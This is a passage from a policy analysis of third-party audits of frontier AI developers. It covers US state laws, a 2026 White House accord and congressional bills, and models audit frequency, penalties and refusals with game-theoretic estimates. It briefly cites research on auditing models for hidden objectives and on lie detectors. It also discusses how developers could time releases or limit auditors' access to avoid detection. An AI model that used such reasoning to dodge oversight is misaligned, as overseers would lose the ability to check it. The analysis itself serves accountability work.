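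The Act also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The outside auditor isn't on that list, even though the Act creates the auditor's job. An employee who told the auditor about a missing record would have to look for protection elsewhere in the law. A simple amendment could add auditors to the list.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but they can report that none were involved.

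New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts included third-party audits, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Lawmakers made these cuts partly to match California, so a developer now faces similar maximum penalties in all three states.

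Other laws regulate the auditors. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from selling AI audits, according to Bruce Barcott in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing. None of the three requires a developer to undergo an audit, but they could help Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" although hardly any exist for frontier models.

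### The White House accord and its deadlines

So far, developers give the federal government access voluntarily. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, expanded its agreements with developers to test models before and after release. An executive order in June created a framework for vetting models for national security risks for up to a month before release, and Newsday (2026) noted that participation was optional. The framework's details were confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish them.

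On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

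Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the external auditor's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is narrower than assessing whether the company has told the truth about the model or whether the model is safe, since a control can work as intended and still miss unsafe behaviour.

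The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The December list of companies has SpaceX where the accord had xAI.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
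| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members meet to check compliance |

The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. It has to hire the auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. A developer that already works with an evaluator may have little to do, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" and doesn't specify how much either must be allowed to see.

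Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a related gap in the accord, which doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise by hiring either a firm that helped design its controls or a demanding one with no ties to it. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is accurate.

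The state laws could give the pledge some force. California and Illinois penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that wrote the accord's external audit into its framework would turn a moral obligation into a legal one. For that reason, its lawyers may advise it to keep the wording loose.

### What Congress might add

In June 2026, members of the U.S. House circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with provisions on independent verification and whistleblowers. By 4 December there were three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

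The three proposals differ most in what a developer must do before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

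Unlike evaluators embedded voluntarily, resident government evaluators would be on site without having to announce a visit, and the developer couldn't send them away after a critical report. If the law instead required approval before release, a developer that refused to cooperate couldn't sell its model. But this requirement would not affect a model that the company uses only internally, unless the law covered internal use as well.

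A mandatory test can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but can't block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute points out that the strength of such a rule is limited by CAISI's capacity. If the agency has staff to test only half of all releases, the other half go out untested, and a developer could improve its odds of avoiding a test by releasing when the agency is busiest.

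### How much assurance to require

None of the laws or pledges specifies how confident an auditor has to be. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would provide a scale for that confidence.

| Level | What the audit provides | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks' check that largely takes the company's statements on trust | Baseline for all frontier AI |
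| 2 | Months of work that can expose sloppiness and selective reporting | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Detection of most deliberate concealment | Very difficult at best |
| 4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Infeasible at present |

An Illinois audit could reach the first or second level, depending on how much the auditor asks for. An audit under the accord could satisfy the pledge without reaching even the first level. Only the EU's powers seem sufficient for the third level, and the AI Office would need far more than legal authority to reach it.

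A developer determined to lie could therefore still pass an inspection at the levels Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. A law could require each report to state its level on the first page, so that readers don't make too much of a clean report.

Brundage and colleagues also list what higher levels would require, including many more auditors, oversight of those auditors, clear liability rules and research on making AI systems easier to audit. They want incentives that reach every leading developer, including those abroad. The accord covers six American companies, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

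### Public inspectors or private auditors

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* makes a good case for public inspectors, although OpenAI would be among the companies they inspect. No private company can match the US government's classified intelligence, experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. An auditor who doesn't know what a real weapons programme needs can't easily judge whether a model would help one.

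Public inspectors also don't depend on developers for future contracts. They can read evidence too sensitive to publish, such as most of what Anthropic removed from METR's report on research speed, and a regulator can act on that evidence.

The main arguments against them concern staffing and politics. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a change of leadership can disrupt an agency quickly. Axios reported that a former Anthropic employee was pushed out as head of CAISI after four days. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may also prefer not to find a problem. In Gujarat, inspectors found plenty of pollution, but the regulator reserved harsh penalties mostly for extreme violations.

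Supporters of a private market argue that it could grow faster and draw on established professions. Desai notes that financial and cybersecurity auditors have spent decades developing rules on competence and independence, and wants AI evaluators to work alongside them. Some firms already offer quarterly retesting of AI agents. Competition might also make audits cheaper, and in the inspection game, cheaper audits make concealment less frequent.

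Barcott compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Arthur Andersen, for instance, collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. Its collapse shows that a failed audit can destroy the auditor, but the penalty came after the fraud had succeeded, and the prospect of it hadn't made the firm careful enough.

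A bad test will miss the same violations whether a public agency or a private firm runs it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

The evidence from Gujarat favours having a public body choose and pay private auditors. The EU can already do this by appointing outside experts. Illinois has part of what it would need, since it will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law. If legislators let the state use these fees to hire auditors, assign them to developers and pick inspection dates at random, developers would lose control over who inspects them and when.

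## A worked estimate of how often to audit at each level of access

An agency that hires auditors and picks releases at random still has to decide how many to pick. Rearranging the deterrence condition gives the minimum share:

**q > (G/L) / d**

The table below applies this to three assumed detection probabilities. A d of 0.1 represents a few days of black-box testing against a problem the developer has disguised, 0.4 represents several weeks of grey-box access, and 0.8 represents months with the weights, internal records and staff. The experiments with planted faults make these figures plausible but don't establish them, especially the 0.8, since none of them included a company's internal records.

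| Gain as a share of the loss (G/L) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 62.5% |

These audit rates are break-even points, so auditors have to exceed them slightly. The 100% entry therefore fails too, since a developer who is certain to be audited would be indifferent between concealing and complying.

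When d is below G/L, even auditing every release does not deter concealment, and deterrence requires deeper access or a heavier penalty. In the bottom row, auditing every release with a d of 0.4 imposes an expected loss of only 0.8 × G. In the top row, a few days of testing on slightly more than one release in ten would be enough. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of G/L before choosing a level of access.

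### When a second audit helps

If k audits of the same release succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds the violation is

**1 − (1 − d)ᵏ**

Two audits with a d of 0.4 give 64%, and three give 78%. With a d of 0.1, passing the 50% needed in the bottom row of the table takes seven audits.

Repeat audits are a poor use of a limited budget, though. Suppose d is 0.4 and auditors can carry out 100 audits across 200 releases. If they audit 100 releases once, a violator faces a 20% chance of detection. If they audit 50 releases twice, the chance falls to 16%, because some second audits find what the first had found. Repeats help only once auditors examine every release and d is still too low.

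Repeat audits also help much less if the auditors use the same method each time. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of finding any violation in one half of all violations and never finds those in the other half. One audit still has a d of 0.4, but two have a 48% chance of finding a violation, instead of the 64% they would have if they were independent, and no number of repeats raises the chance above 50%. In Anthropic's replay of the hidden-objective game, one AI agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and a pool of many agents in 42%, which four independent attempts would have matched.

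Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors and tested them on an unfamiliar kind of lie. The detectors did best when they saw only the text and a summary of the word probabilities, and slightly worse when they also saw activations. A second audit may therefore add the most if it uses a different method, even one that needs less access.

### What a delayed release costs

Suppose a developer finds a problem just before a release and would need a month to fix it. G is the cost of that month's delay. Public accounts don't show this cost directly, so the estimate has to start from revenue.

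Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of about $81 billion at the end of October. That is $6.75 billion a month. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

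A delay would cost only part of this revenue, because older models stay on sale. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20% below internal expectations. That implies the company expected about $62.5 billion, a gap of $12.5 billion a year, or about $1 billion a month. The poor reception of GPT-6.2 explains at least some of the gap. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a delay, because GPT-6.2 was disappointing rather than late, but either problem gives customers less reason to spend more.

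| Estimate | Assumption | G for a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% of Anthropic's monthly revenue depends on the new model | $0.34 billion |
| Central | The delay costs as much as OpenAI's monthly shortfall | $1 billion |
| High | Anthropic has to stop selling all its models for the month | $6.75 billion |

The central figure is ten times the $100 million in the running example. Revenue overstates lost profit if a delay also saves money on computing. But Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion by early November, nearly all for computing, so it would have to pay for much of that capacity even during a delay.

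### What a developer stands to lose

The largest fine for a first violation under the state laws is $1 million. Anthropic takes in that much about every six and a half minutes. If G is $1 billion, G/L is 1,000. Even at $3 million for each later violation, a state would have to prove more than 300 of them for the fines to match the gain.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a more serious threat. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, and another quarter at October's run rate would bring the year to about $53.5 billion. The maximum fine would then be about $1.6 billion. The other losses in the next table rest on cruder assumptions.

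| Loss if caught | L | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fine for a first violation | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Top EU fine | $1.6 billion | Impossible | Impossible | 78% |
| The same, and a regulator blocks a model that earns a third of revenue for a month | $3.85 billion | Impossible | 65% | 32% |
| Top EU fine, and customers who bring in 10% of revenue leave for a year | $9.7 billion | Impossible | 26% | 13% |
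| A 5% fall in a market value of $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | 13% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

On these figures, fines alone deter concealment only if the developer expects the maximum fine and deep audits cover most releases. Losing customers matters more than the fine. The fourth row gives almost the same audit frequencies as the running example because G and L are both about ten times larger.

The required audit rates are very sensitive to G. If L is $9.7 billion and d is 0.8, about 4% of releases must be audited with the low estimate of G and 87% with the high one. If a problem took three months to fix instead of one, the required rate would rise from 13% to 39%.

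The last row uses the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic went public in November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The 5% fall is a guess, and shareholders, including executives who own shares, would bear that loss rather than the company. Volkswagen's emissions fraud cost it more than €30 billion, which lies between the amounts in the last two rows. Damages owed to people harmed by a model would add to any of these losses.

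One real case suggests investors may react less than the last row assumes. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

During the block, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The low end of the forecast range for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered towards $720 billion once the controls ended. FutureSearch thought the rest of the business was largely unaffected, partly because Anthropic's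 fast-growing coding product used other models.

These are forecasts, so they don't measure what the block cost. Revenue rose 47% in the following quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) notes that this was slower growth than before, but it isn't clear from the totals how much the block contributed to the slowdown. On this evidence, a block of a few weeks on one or two models belongs near the third row of the table, not the last.

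A loss also deters concealment only to the extent that a developer can avoid the loss by being honest. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists other government actions that Anthropic described to investors as risks, including a presidential order in February for federal agencies to stop using its models. If a developer expects the same political trouble whether or not it is honest, that trouble adds nothing to L.

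A law could avoid much of this guesswork by tying the fine to the gain. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, note that China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. Applied to the gain from concealment, those multiples would put G/L between 0.1 and 0.2, whatever the release was worth. Auditors with a d of 0.4 would then have to cover 25% to 50% of releases. The regulator would still have to estimate the gain, but only in cases where it had caught a developer concealing something.

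### The penalty an honest developer would accept

Heavier penalties reduce the number of audits needed, and so the cost of auditing. But auditors sometimes accuse innocent developers, so heavier penalties also give honest developers more reason to leave a voluntary scheme.

Let M be what an honest developer gains per release from belonging to the scheme, for instance through contracts with customers who insist on audited models. If a false accusation costs as much as a true one, the developer will stay only if M is greater than q × a × L. Deterring a dishonest developer requires q × (d − a) × L > G. Raising q or L makes deterrence easier but drives honest developers away. Both conditions can hold only if

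**M > G × a / (d − a)**

The formula no longer includes the audit frequency or the penalty, so if membership is worth less than this minimum, no frequency or penalty can make the scheme work. With G at $1 billion, the minimum values of M are as follows.

| False alarms | d = 0.1 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $143 million | $67 million |
| 1% | $111 million | $26 million | $13 million |
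| 5%, but an appeal spares the innocent 90% of the loss | $53 million | $13 million | $6 million |

Suppose membership is worth $50 million per release and auditors examine one release in four. With a false alarm rate of 5%, an honest developer would accept a penalty of up to $4 billion. Even the deep audit needs a penalty of $5.3 billion to deter, so the scheme fails. If auditors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, the most an honest developer would accept rises to $20 billion, and the penalty needed to deter falls slightly, to $5.1 billion.

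A fast and fair appeal helps even more than the lower false alarm rate, and is probably easier to provide. A legal duty to admit auditors would make M unnecessary, but false accusations would still harm innocent developers.

### Refusing the auditors

Once auditors have selected a release, its developer can let them in or refuse and pay a penalty, R. A developer with something to hide will let them in only if R is greater than its expected loss from the audit, d × L. If L is $9.7 billion, R must exceed $3.9 billion when d is 0.4 and $7.8 billion when d is 0.8.

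A guilty developer therefore has more reason to refuse a good audit than a bad one. It might agree to a week of black-box testing but refuse to hand over its logs, so the rules should treat refusing the required depth of access as refusing the audit. Setting R equal to L makes letting the auditors in the better choice for a guilty developer at every depth, because the auditors might miss the violation, whereas the penalty for refusing is certain.

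A smaller R can still deter violations, because whether a violator would refuse doesn't matter if nobody violates. The penalty then only has to exceed G/q, which is $4 billion if auditors select one release in four. The top EU fine for refusing, about $1.6 billion, would be enough only if the AI Office selected more than 62% of releases.

Honest developers may also refuse if they have secrets that they value more than R. Suppose that 5% of developers are concealing something and all of them refuse, along with 10% of the honest ones. Only about a third of refusals would come from guilty developers, so a regulator that treated refusal as proof of guilt would usually be wrong. If managed access cut refusals among honest developers to 1%, about 84% of refusals would come from guilty ones. Protecting secrets therefore makes refusal stronger evidence of concealment, which makes a severe penalty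 for refusing easier to justify.

Besides fining a developer that refuses an audit, a regulator could bar it from selling any of its models until it admits the auditors. At Anthropic's October run rate, that would cost the company about $222 million a day, reaching about $4 billion after 18 days and $7.8 billion after about five weeks. The developer could end the penalty at any time by cooperating. But it could also refuse for a week, destroy the evidence and then admit the auditors, so the order would have to require it to preserve records from the first day.

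Governments might hesitate to cut off businesses that depend on these models, but the June export controls make the threat to do so more believable, at least in the United States. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5. That is one side's account, and the dispute was about fixing a weakness in the model, not about admitting auditors. FutureSearch reports that the model returned on 1 July after Anthropic added a filter that stopped the reported attack in more than 99% of cases.

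### Problems the developer doesn't know about

The frequencies that deter concealment are far too low for finding faults that the developer itself has missed.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 releases contain a serious fault unknown to the developer. Deep audits of 12.5% of releases would find about ten of these faults, while deep audits of every release would find 80. If an audit costs $2 million and each fault would do $50 million of harm, as in the earlier illustration, auditing every release would cost $2 billion and prevent $4 billion of harm, so it would be worth the money even if deterrence had already ended all concealment.

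Penalties that apply only to known problems can also discourage a developer from looking for them. Assume that an internal test costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a problem that takes a month to fix. A developer that runs the test and behaves honestly expects to lose $5 million plus a tenth of $1 billion, or $105 million. Skipping the test avoids that expected loss, and if the auditors later find the problem, the developer can truthfully say it didn't know.

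A regulator could respond by also penalizing developers for problems they didn't know about. If auditors examine a quarter of releases with a d of 0.8, a penalty of just over $5 billion deters concealment, and one of just over $5.25 billion would also make testing worthwhile. But this would punish careful developers whose tests had missed a problem as harshly as those that never tested.

A duty to test needs a much smaller penalty. If the developer has to file its test results before release, the regulator would almost certainly notice if they were missing. A penalty above $105 million is then enough. That is about a fiftieth of the other figure, though still over 100 times the state maximum for a first violation. A developer could still choose a test it expects to find nothing, so someone else should choose at least some of the tests.

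Reducing what a developer loses by reporting a problem would also help. If the developer may still release the model on time with the risky feature switched off, it gives up less than a month's sales. That lowers G, which reduces the temptation both to conceal problems and to avoid looking for them.

The example leaves out developers' ordinary reasons for testing. They want to find faults before their customers do, and many test extensively without any threat. The incentive not to look is probably strongest for dangers that customers would never notice.

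### Companies in a race

In the central estimate, the developer loses a month's sales and then catches up, but in a close race it might not catch up. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was gaining market share while OpenAI's sales stalled. If a month's delay opened a gap like OpenAI's for a whole year, G would be $12.5 billion, more than the $9.7 billion loss in the table. At that penalty, even an audit that was certain to find the violation could not deter concealment.

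Each developer's gain can also depend on what its rivals do. Suppose that two developers each gain $1 billion by concealing a problem if the other complies, but $3 billion if the other conceals, because an honest company would then fall behind. If L is $10 billion, d is 0.4 and q is 50%, the expected loss from concealing is $2 billion. The same audits can therefore lead both developers to comply or both to conceal, depending on what each expects the other to do.

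Auditing more than 75% of releases would remove the bad result, because the expected loss would exceed $3 billion. Das and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, and judge an audit plan by the worst equilibrium the audited parties could settle into. They also find that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts an auditor that commits to its plan in advance, even in that worst equilibrium. Their model has many small applicants for benefits or loans, so it doesn't capture a race between a few companies, but the reason for planning around the worst case is the same.

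A company in financial trouble is even harder to deter, because a penalty can't take more than the company has. If it will fail without a successful release, it may have little more to lose by being caught. OpenAI doesn't seem close to that point. Forlini cites a source who puts its balance sheet at $130 billion, against a projected cash burn of $45 billion this year. A smaller developer might reach that point much sooner.

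### Harms that no penalty can repay

The deterrence condition doesn't include harm to the public. With d at 0.8 and G/L at 0.1, the required audit rate is 12.5% whether the hidden problem would cause some bad financial advice or help someone start an epidemic. A fine can exceed the developer's gain and still be tiny compared with the damage.

This matters because deterrence sometimes fails. A manager may misjudge the odds, or care more about this quarter's results than about a fine in three years. Suppose a developer conceals a catastrophic problem in one in 1,000 releases despite the threat, and the harm would be $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $1 billion per release. A deep audit that finishes before the release would prevent $800 million of that expected harm for about $2 million, provided the auditors can stop the release.

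For such dangers, auditors should examine every release, even where a much lower rate would deter concealment. With a d of 0.8, audits would still miss one hidden problem in five, and a heavier penalty does nothing about those already missed.
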